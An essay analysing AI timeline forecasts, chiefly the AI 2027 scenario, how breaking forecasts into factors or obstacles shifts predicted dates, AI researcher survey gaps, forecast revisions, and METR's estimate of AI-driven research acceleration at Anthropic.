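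Kokotajlo and colleagues may have been affected too. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. If Koehler is right, more than a year of treating a fast takeoff as true should have made them more confident in it. Yet Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, because of new evidence and more careful modelling. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because his median might have moved further without writing the story.

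An outcome can also seem less likely when a story about it is hard to write. The team wanted an ending in which humanity survives even if making AI safe takes much longer than a few months. Lifland said they tried for a while and couldn't write one that seemed realistic, because it required such unlikely behaviour from governments. He considered this a valuable result. But the difficulty of writing a plot is only a rough guide to what will happen, because events can unfold in ways the writers didn't think of.

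The published scenario has two endings: the leading company keeps racing in one and slows down in the other. Lifland said that a single ending might have made the team look more confident than they were. The two endings probably do make readers less sure about whether AI will kill everyone. They differ much less on timing, because the story splits only after AI has taken over most AI research, and superintelligence arrives soon afterwards in both. Hirt and Markman's football experiment suggests that even two versions of the same outcome can help, but their students wrote the explanations themselves. A competing story in which automation takes until 2035 would better test a reader's belief that it will happen in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

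### The date in the story and the credibility of the model

The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but it was not their median. The most likely year can still be improbable. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but the forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that it is wrong. At publication, the difference between Kokotajlo's median and the story's date appeared in a footnote. In November 2025, more than seven months later, the authors added a note to the main page "to prevent misunderstandings", which suggests that many readers had thought the team expected 2027.

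The team also chose the story's date before finishing the forecasting model. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began, and Lifland told AXRP that they finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts late in the project, mostly to explain their reasoning. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they left the date unchanged.

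Titotal, the physicist who found an error in the timelines model, thought so many people might have taken the project seriously because it combined a compelling story with seemingly rigorous research. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Titotal thought the model was too weak to deserve this attention. Another critic called the scenario an advocacy document, with the supporting research on a secondary page for readers still interested after the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aim for predictive accuracy and aren't recommending either ending. In Reboot's *the future is constructed not predicted*, one speaker regretted that so much research had gone into a "very neat narrative" instead of an account of what drives AI progress and how people could change its direction.

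Titotal is right that a good story can make readers trust a model they haven't examined. However, the AI 2027 team also published the model's code, which allowed titotal to examine it, and the supplements show much more uncertainty than the story does. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, recommend using scenarios and numerical forecasts together, and AI 2027 combines them more fully than most scenarios do.

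The same forecast can seem much less likely when presented as a list of conditions. In *When Decades Become Days*, Newman argued that a short timeline requires AI to speed up its own development enormously, to become good at a wide range of tasks, and to do so without much feedback from the outside world. People also have to start the process without much help from AI, and no unexpected obstacle can get in the way. A reader who gives each of the five conditions a 70% probability and multiplies them gets 17%. That figure may be too low for the reasons Yudkowsky gave, and the story may make the forecast seem too likely.

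No experiment appears to have measured how reading AI 2027 changes people's forecasts. The number of visitors shows that the story attracted attention but not whether it changed anyone's forecast, and people who already expected fast progress were probably more likely to read it. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could randomly assign people to read the scenario, the numerical supplements, an equally vivid story set ten years later, or nothing, and then ask everyone when they expect AI research to be automated. If the two stories moved the answers in opposite directions, the effect would come from vividness rather than from anything the readers had learned about AI.

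## The same AI forecast made at different levels of detail

Psychologists have mostly studied listing with everyday tasks and short questions. A few AI forecasters have answered much the same question about AI twice, once as a whole and once in parts, which is the closest this field has to a direct test. Those who listed obstacles usually predicted slower progress. Those who listed sources of speedup sometimes predicted much faster progress, though less consistently than the averages suggest.

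### Speedups listed factor by factor

Kokotajlo and Lifland used three methods to estimate how many times faster AI software would improve with a superhuman AI researcher. For the most detailed estimate, they started with the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 and multiplied it by a factor for each of seven further effects. The midpoints in the table are geometric means.

| Effect | Range | Midpoint |
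|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder's multiplier | 5 | 5 |
| Concentrating computing power on the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 | 2.1 |
| Debugging experiment designs and stopping failures early | 1.5 to 3 | 2.1 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.5 to 3 | 2.1 |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Blind spots that identical copies share | 0.3 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Better research taste from more researchers | 2 to 8 | 4 |
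| Better research taste from better researchers | 1.5 to 5 | 2.7 |

The midpoints multiply to about 370. Kokotajlo and Lifland simulated the full ranges and got 417, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900. Their other two methods gave 26 (8 to 139) and 24 (5 to 112). They adopted 25 and said that 417 "feels too high".

The choice between 25 and 417 greatly affects the takeoff forecast, because the multipliers for the next two milestones are set at 10 and 80 times this one. With 25, the central estimates for the three gaps add up to about ten months, ignoring the chance that the first gap doesn't exist. With 417, they add up to two and a half months, and the last two gaps, which contain 114 years of human work, together take about ten days.

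Modest errors in each factor could explain the difference. The seven factors multiply to about 83, but they should multiply to only 5 to get from 5 to 25. Overestimating each factor by half is enough to raise the product from 5 to about 83. This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, because slightly overestimating the speedup from each of many sources makes progress look far too fast.

The effects also overlap. Stopping a bad experiment early saves computing power, and so does having the judgement not to run it, but a company can't save the same computing power twice. Multiplying the factors counts both savings in full.

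The most detailed estimate also had the narrowest range proportionally. Its top is 15 times its bottom, compared with 17 and 22 times for the other two methods. Treating the factors as independent would narrow the range. Kokotajlo and Lifland adopted the figure of 25, which is far outside the range, and so implied that the range was much too narrow.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the other two methods gave such similar answers, and trusted them more. But both methods include a factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. This factor is based on a survey of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real company, with its mixture of staff, is halfway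 between the two in multiplicative terms, so they used the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5. The methods agree even without this factor, at about 10 each, but an error in it would affect both estimates. If the right figure is 1.25, the bottom of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range, the estimates fall to about 13 and 12.

This comparison can't show which estimate is right. Kokotajlo and Lifland saw all three results before choosing one. The estimate of 26 is also a product of four factors, so they compared a longer list of factors with a shorter one. Both lower estimates depend on small, informal surveys.

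Their rejection of 417 also casts doubt on the superhuman coder's multiplier, which comes from the same kind of list. They acknowledge that the "implausibly high" result for the later milestone is a reason to lower the coder's multiplier, but they lowered it only from 5.8 to 5.

### Thirty fast copies of every researcher

The estimate of 24 starts from interviews described in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each staff member. The copies would have the same skills but think 30 times as fast, and the computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

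The researchers first estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone. They then considered AI progress as a whole, for example by estimating how long ten years of ordinary progress would take. Later the interviewers asked about four gains: experiments without bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments wherever possible, and a better division of staff and computing power between projects.

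Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that the direct answers averaged about 5 and the products of the separate gains about 14, using geometric means. They wrote that the products were "typically" much higher than the direct answers. The individual answers give a less consistent picture:

| Researcher | Speedup of AI progress as a whole | Product of the four gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.9 |
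| 2 | 3.3 | Incomplete |
| 3 | 20 | 400 to 20,000 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 | Incomplete |
| 5 | 3 to 10 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

Researchers 2 and 4 described some of the gains only in words. Of the other three, only Researcher 3 gave separate gains that multiply to more than the direct answer. If Kokotajlo and Lifland used the geometric midpoint of Researcher 3's range, about 2,800, then the products for the other four average about 4, close to the 3.5 average of their direct answers. So the difference between 5 and 14 probably comes almost entirely from Researcher 3.

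Researcher 5's answers differ in the opposite direction. The four gains multiply to at most 1.5, but the researcher expected progress to be 3 to 10 times as fast. Most of that speedup must come from benefits missing from the interviewers' list, such as faster coding or better training data. A list of speedups can therefore be as incomplete as a list of obstacles.

Even for Researcher 3, the two figures measure slightly different things. Most of the separate answers were about how much sooner the experimental part of a project would finish. Halving the time experiments take shortens the whole project by less than half, unless the project consists only of experiments. Multiplying the gains therefore exaggerates what the researchers believed about AI progress as a whole.

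The researchers disagreed far more about the parts than about the whole. Their direct answers ranged from 1.5 to 20, while the products of their estimates for the parts ranged from 1.4 to 20,000. Researcher 3 expected a better division of staff and computing power to give a speedup of 10 to 100 times, while Researcher 4 said it "doesn't matter very much". The spread may not be typical, because there were only five researchers, all from the interviewers' professional networks. Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

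### Obstacles listed gap by gap

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic used two models to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one extends the trend in time horizons. The more detailed one, called "benchmarks and gaps", starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which METR had timed skilled people for up to eight hours. It estimates when AI will match the best person on these problems, then adds time for seven further gaps.

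Four of the gaps come from METR's paper on RE-Bench, which lists ways the benchmark's problems are easier than real research. Lifland and Jurkovic added specialised skills, cost and speed, and an allowance for "unknown unknowns". They defined each milestone to be strictly harder than the one before, so that the times could be added. For example, an AI first has to complete month-long projects with clear instructions and automatic tests, then do the same in codebases of more than 500,000 lines, and then do so without the tests and with only a vague description of the goal.

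Forecasters from FutureSearch estimated the same seven gaps. The figures below are medians in months, with 80% ranges, assuming that AI keeps improving at its 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) |
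| Several interacting projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) |
| Unknown unknowns | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The allowance for unknown unknowns is about 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. These percentages are rough because medians don't add.

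The two models gave these dates for the superhuman coder:

| Forecaster | Simple model (80% range) | Detailed model (80% range) | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | August 2027 (2025 to 2039) | December 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 |

Listing the gaps moved Lifland's median 16 months later. Jurkovic's median stayed in 2027, but the top of his range moved from 2033 to 2044. The more detailed model therefore gave a wider range, although splitting a forecast into independent parts narrows its range. Lifland and Jurkovic avoided that narrowing by giving most gaps very wide ranges and assuming a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps.

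Lifland's ten-year requirement in the simple model already allowed for many of the gaps, so the two models partly estimate the same obstacles in different ways. This overlap probably reduced the difference between his two dates. A first round of corrections in May 2025 moved his medians to February 2029 and March 2030, 13 months apart.

FutureSearch's median was more than three years later than Lifland's, even though both used the same list of gaps and the same forecast for RE-Bench. This difference is larger than the one between Lifland's two models. FutureSearch expected AI to reach longer tasks sooner than Lifland did, but allowed much more time for obstacles that are hard to measure. It gave 33 months to missing feedback and unknown unknowns together, compared with 11.5 for Lifland and 6 for Jurkovic. The time forecasters allowed for each obstacle therefore affected the date more than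 whether they listed obstacles separately.

These allowances were mostly guesses. Jurkovic's written reasoning about missing feedback implied a gap of about 6 to 12 months, but he entered 3 months. He also thought that skills learned on easily checked tasks might well transfer to vaguer ones. The allowance for unknown unknowns, the one row meant to cover unlisted work, had the least reasoning behind it. Neither Jurkovic nor Lifland explained theirs, and FutureSearch repeated its explanation for missing feedback word for word.

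The allowance also has little effect on the date. The model includes a speedup from AI help, so 5.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace takes less than three months on Lifland's central figures. Doubling the allowance would delay the date by less than three months.

Lifland's allowance for gaps he didn't name adds 15% to the 37 months for those he did. Jurkovic's allowance adds 10% and FutureSearch's adds 25%. All three are below the typical software overrun of 30–40% in Moløkken and Jørgensen's review, though those overruns include mistakes about work that planners had listed. All the forecasters then added at least a year to their final medians to account for influences outside the model.

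### Every task and every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) provides a much larger comparison, from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Each respondent randomly received one of two questions about when machines would surpass people at all work, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other.

One group of 1,714 respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt.

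An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. But in the combined forecast, which averages respondents' probabilities for each year, the date for occupations was 69 years later. The two earlier surveys had similar gaps. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 survey, gave a 50% chance of automating all occupations within 122 years.

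| Survey | Every task: 10% chance | Every task: 50% chance | Every occupation: 10% chance | Every occupation: 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The size of the gap depends on the statistical method. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, and for occupations these went no further than 50 years. A date 93 years away therefore depends heavily on the curves that the researchers fitted to the answers. Adamczewski (2024) reports in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that, by the same method, the chance of automating every occupation doesn't reach 80% until 2843. His own analysis combines the two questions and uses medians instead of averages, which gives an even chance by 2073.

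But the gap also appears in the original answers. The median respondent expected it to take 20 years to reach a 50% chance for all tasks, and 70 years for all occupations. When asked for the chance within 20 years, the median respondent said 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

The survey also asked about AI research itself, both as a task and as an occupation. One task was to take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, carry out a study without human help and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The combined forecast gave this an even chance within 19 years, by about 2042. Respondents expected the occupation of "AI researcher" to be automated later than any of the 39 tasks, the last of which was 27 years away. They therefore expected machines to surpass people at every task in 2047, but not to be able to replace AI researchers until after 2050.

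It is reasonable for the forecasts for the paper and the occupation to differ somewhat, because an AI researcher also chooses questions, runs projects and works with other people. But these extra duties can't explain why the forecast for the occupation was later than the forecast for every task. The forecast for AI researchers was also unstable. It moved 25 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts, which ran the survey.

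### Why the two dates differ

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the version of the paper published in 2025, say they do not know what caused the gap. One possibility is that thinking about particular jobs made people notice more obstacles. Respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before estimating one for all occupations. They also named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimated when machines would be able to do it. Someone who had just estimated 80 years for that job, for example, could hardly then estimate 50 years for all occupations.

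If this explains the gap, people who consider "every task" in general terms overlook difficult work, as critics of coarse forecasts claim. Respondents most often chose computing and mathematics jobs as the last to be automated, ahead of jobs in science and healthcare. They may have thought of more obstacles in work they knew well, or they may have overrated their own profession. The survey doesn't show whether the later date is more accurate.

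Another possible explanation is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents who expected a war or some other catastrophe would therefore give later dates for occupations. But they would have to be extremely pessimistic. A person who held both median beliefs about the next 20 years, 30% for tasks without disruption and 2% for occupations, would have to think the chance of a disruption in that time was at least 93%.

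Respondents may also have understood the words differently. Grace and colleagues suggest that people might include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. This could explain a late date for surgeons but is less convincing for AI researchers, who do most of their work on computers. "Task" may also suggest something short and well defined, in which case the first group wasn't considering anyone's whole job. Some people may have taken "full automation of labor" to mean the point when employers would replace their staff, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

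Adamczewski found that in the answers about occupations for 2080 and 2100, many respondents gave a probability near zero and many others gave one near 100%, with few in between. The answers about tasks never split so sharply. Respondents may have read the question about occupations in different ways, or they may have disagreed about the future.

A better test would ask everyone the same question about all occupations, but have a random half estimate dates for particular jobs first. Any difference between the two groups' answers would then come from the examples. In the existing survey, the examples, the definitions and the assumption about disruption all changed together, so nobody can separate their effects.

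Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it, and extrapolated from that pace. The median projection was 19 years until human-level performance, much closer to the 24 years in the combined forecast for every task than to the 93 for every occupation. The projection supports the earlier date only weakly, because reaching human level in one area of AI is easier than automating every job, and because it assumes that the remaining distance will be no harder to cover than the distance already covered.

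The way the survey asked for forecasts also had a large effect, separate from the level of detail. For the question about every task, people who gave a year for each of three probabilities put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for each of three years put it 34 years away. The definition and the number of parts were the same in both versions.

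## How the forecasts have fared so far

If coarse forecasts of automated AI research are biased towards early dates, forecasters should keep moving their dates later as they discover work they had left out. Unbiased forecasters also change their dates, but the direction should be unpredictable, because they would already have made any change they could foresee.

The AI Futures Project has published enough forecasts since April 2025 to show which way its dates have moved:

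| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland moved his date later once and then earlier three times, the last time for a more demanding milestone. Forecasters made these revisions in response to new evidence and better models. None of the dates has passed yet, so it is too early to tell which forecast was right.

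### The five-year delay of December 2025

The December 2025 revision looks most like the correction of a bias towards speed. With every input at its median, the group's old time horizon model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the model that replaced it said December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to four causes:

| Cause | Delay | Type of correction |
|---|---|---|
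| New estimates, mostly about the time horizon trend | About 1 year | New data (0.6 years) and changed judgements |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years | An omitted factor, a programming error and a more cautious assumption |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year | Changed projections |
| Experiments need computing power | About 1 year | An omitted factor |

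One part of the two-year item is that the old model left out diminishing returns. If AI doubled the speed of software research and kept it doubled, the model had software improving twice as fast forever. The forecasters hadn't realised they were assuming this. Another part is that the old model overestimated the speedup from AIs only partway to a superhuman coder. It assumed that an AI halfway there, measured in effective compute, would provide half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a superhuman coder makes progress 5 times faster, the halfway AI makes it √5, or about 2.2, times faster. The new model assumes a smaller speedup. About half of this second correction came from a programming error and half from the choice of method.

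Omitted factors therefore explain between one and three of the five years. The old model left out diminishing returns and the shortage of computing power for experiments, although the group's own takeoff forecast, published alongside it, had allowed for both. The forecasters already knew about these factors and didn't need a longer list of tasks to find them.

The new, more detailed model has a longer median takeoff than the old one, but it gives a lower probability to both very slow and very fast takeoffs. The old model held the supply of chips fixed, so a takeoff that slowed down could take decades. The new model lets the supply grow, which shortens many of those slow takeoffs.

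Kokotajlo had doubts about the later dates. He wrote that his intuition put an automated coder no more than five years away, but he thought it was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. He also thought progress on benchmarks would more likely than not slow within a year or two, because companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and couldn't keep expanding it at that rate. This obstacle was specific and reasonable, but three months later the group found that progress in coding had been faster than it expected. It shortened its estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

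### Progress compared with the scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the events of 2025 with the AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated a pace for each numerical prediction, with 100% meaning that reality had kept up with the scenario. Overall, progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though the figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging over categories, as they preferred, gives 58–66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

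The accuracy of the predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The time horizon trend ran at 1.04 times the pace of the group's April 2025 model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which it had drawn incorrectly. The speedup of AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

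A pace of 65% is evidence against the scenario's dates, but much weaker evidence against its authors' own forecasts, because their medians were later than the dates in the story. The scenario was published in April 2025 and has a superhuman coder arriving 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65% of that pace, the milestone would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028, a year later than in the story but still well before Lifland's median of 2030.

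The gap narrowed, although Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected it to widen because they thought spending on training and the number of researchers could not keep growing so quickly. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest surprise came on 5 November 2026, when METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.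 It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes had been more important in late 2025.

Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models, and not internal ones, could argue that one exceptional model, Claude Mythos, jumped ahead while the underlying pace stayed the same.

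Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Applying that calculation to METR's other estimates shows how uncertain the result is:

| Overall acceleration | AI's contribution if it explains 80% | AI's contribution if it explains half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
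| 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 2.9 | 2.34 | 1.70 |

On the central reading, the AI-driven speedup was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt's forecast was almost exactly right if the correct figure is the one that includes other companies' models.

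The acceleration had probably begun before the August forecast. METR considers it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The forecasters may therefore have misjudged how much AI research had already accelerated, as well as how much it would accelerate later.

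The forecast was too slow, the opposite of what a bias towards speed would produce, and the error concerned something the group had recently corrected. Two of the five years added in December 2025 came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Fixing the programming error and including diminishing returns improved the model, but these changes removed an early speedup that now seems to have happened. The old model may have been closer to the truth about this speedup because its errors offset something else it was missing.

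Lifland and colleagues considered whether they had chosen the wrong inputs or built the wrong model. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. So it is unclear whether they left out a source of speedup, underestimated one they had included, or relied on a measurement that is too high.

### The new forecast

All of the forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. They used their existing model and several simpler extrapolations:

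| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speedup gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
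| Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The February 2027 date deserves the least trust because it comes from the small minority of simulations that matched METR's estimate, in a model that had just been wrong by a large margin. Requiring those simulations to also show a modest speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 gives a later date, because the simulations that meet both conditions have slower growth than most of those that match METR's estimate.

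The simpler methods are much coarser than the model and mostly ignore any further acceleration from automation, which would make them predict progress that is too slow. However, several of them rely on recent figures from the same company, Anthropic. If its employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or if the past year was exceptional, the methods can agree and still be wrong.

Mowshowitz expected fast progress before the METR report and thinks some people have now overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

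### How much faster researchers are working

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must have sped up researchers' work on software if it has doubled the pace of AI progress. AI improves through more training compute and better software, and AI help speeds up only the software. If software normally provides between half and two-thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra gives a range of 2 to 3 times because AI may not explain all of the acceleration.

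Software progress also depends on computing power for experiments. In Davidson's formula with ρ at zero, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to be 4 to 9 times as fast. Easy improvements also run out sooner when progress is faster, and Cotra raises the estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure of around 12 in informal polls.

Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, having earlier published an article that largely supported METR's conclusions. Even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI models. Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree. The polls also used emoji reactions on Slack, a workplace chat service, and people may say "12 times" more readily than the equivalent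 "1,100% more productive".

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a labour speedup of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. This probably understates AI's total effect, because it leaves out whatever help researchers already got from GPT-5.2. Tadepalli also expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

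Tadepalli's other explanation is that the compute used for experiments has grown faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but did not rule this out. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Twice as much experiment compute as the earlier trend implies would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Combined with the speedup from OpenAI's survey, it would make progress roughly 1.4 times as fast. That would fully explain METR's lower estimate, but less than half of a doubling in the pace of progress.

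The disagreement matters for the forecast because AI that speeds up research can improve itself further, whereas a company can shift computing power from other uses into experiments only until there is none left to shift.

### What happened when METR timed developers

Both sides rely on people's reports of their own productivity, which have been unreliable. In a randomised trial by METR in 2025, experienced software developers expected AI tools to speed them up, but the tools slowed them down. Few other studies have compared a predicted effect of AI on technical work with a measured one. The developers may have pictured the code that AI would write and overlooked the time they would spend checking and correcting it, the error that critics of coarse forecasts describe.

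The result did not stay true for long. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, in which AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR believes this understates the benefit, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that would make them do some tasks without it.

Self-reports remain much higher. In a survey published in May 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value (METR 2026). METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured productivity, gave the lowest answers of any group. Looking back, respondents thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the trial found that it was slowing developers down. The survey and the trial covered different people, so this comparison only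 suggests that respondents overestimated AI's earlier benefit.

The same disagreement appeared at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, when employees reported being about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives Greenblatt's best guess of the true speedup, about 1.55x. The excess over 1 would have had to double four times in about six months to reach Cotra's figure of 10x by October. Kokotajlo had assumed one doubling every five months. Either AI's usefulness grew extremely quickly, Greenblatt's starting figure was too low, or Cotra's is too high.

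### Other forecasts, and the part nobody has tested

Some older coarse forecasts predicted progress that was too slow. In 2020 Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive from four main components: the computing power needed, its price, willingness to spend money on it, and progress in algorithms. The median estimate was 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the forecast was close on prices and spending but badly wrong about algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the predicted 30%. Over five years, those rates compound to a 243-fold and a fourfold improvement, respectively. Cotra had acknowledged doing "very little research" on this component. The forecast also ignored the possibility of longer training runs, which made its predicted date later.

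Less detailed forecasts also have mixed records. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010, which was far too early. Around 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used a similar comparison to estimate a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he has kept to that date. AI Futures Project considers this method's record surprisingly good, though people are more likely to remember old forecasts that still look plausible.

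Over a shorter period, more people have underestimated progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's comparison doesn't separate detailed forecasts from coarse ones, so it can't show that level of detail caused any of these errors.

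Evidence from everyday research points the other way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in the companies' own work. The time horizon in the AI 2027 scenario is more than 110 times as long as either company's figure, and estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long. At OpenAI the gap grew between June and October. The curve that the AI 2027 team drew incorrectly may explain part of the scenario's gap, but it can't explain the gap for the METR-based estimates. Real research evidently includes much work that the tests leave out, as critics of coarse forecasts would expect. Yet even if a company's AIs still fail at long, messy tasks, they can speed up its progress if people divide the work into pieces that the AIs can handle.

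METR's team also looked for bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year and found no obvious ones, although Anthropic redacted that analysis. The team could search for unlisted work more directly than any forecaster outside the company. But the search covers only bottlenecks that people can recognise while they still do much of the research, and some may not appear until everything else is faster.

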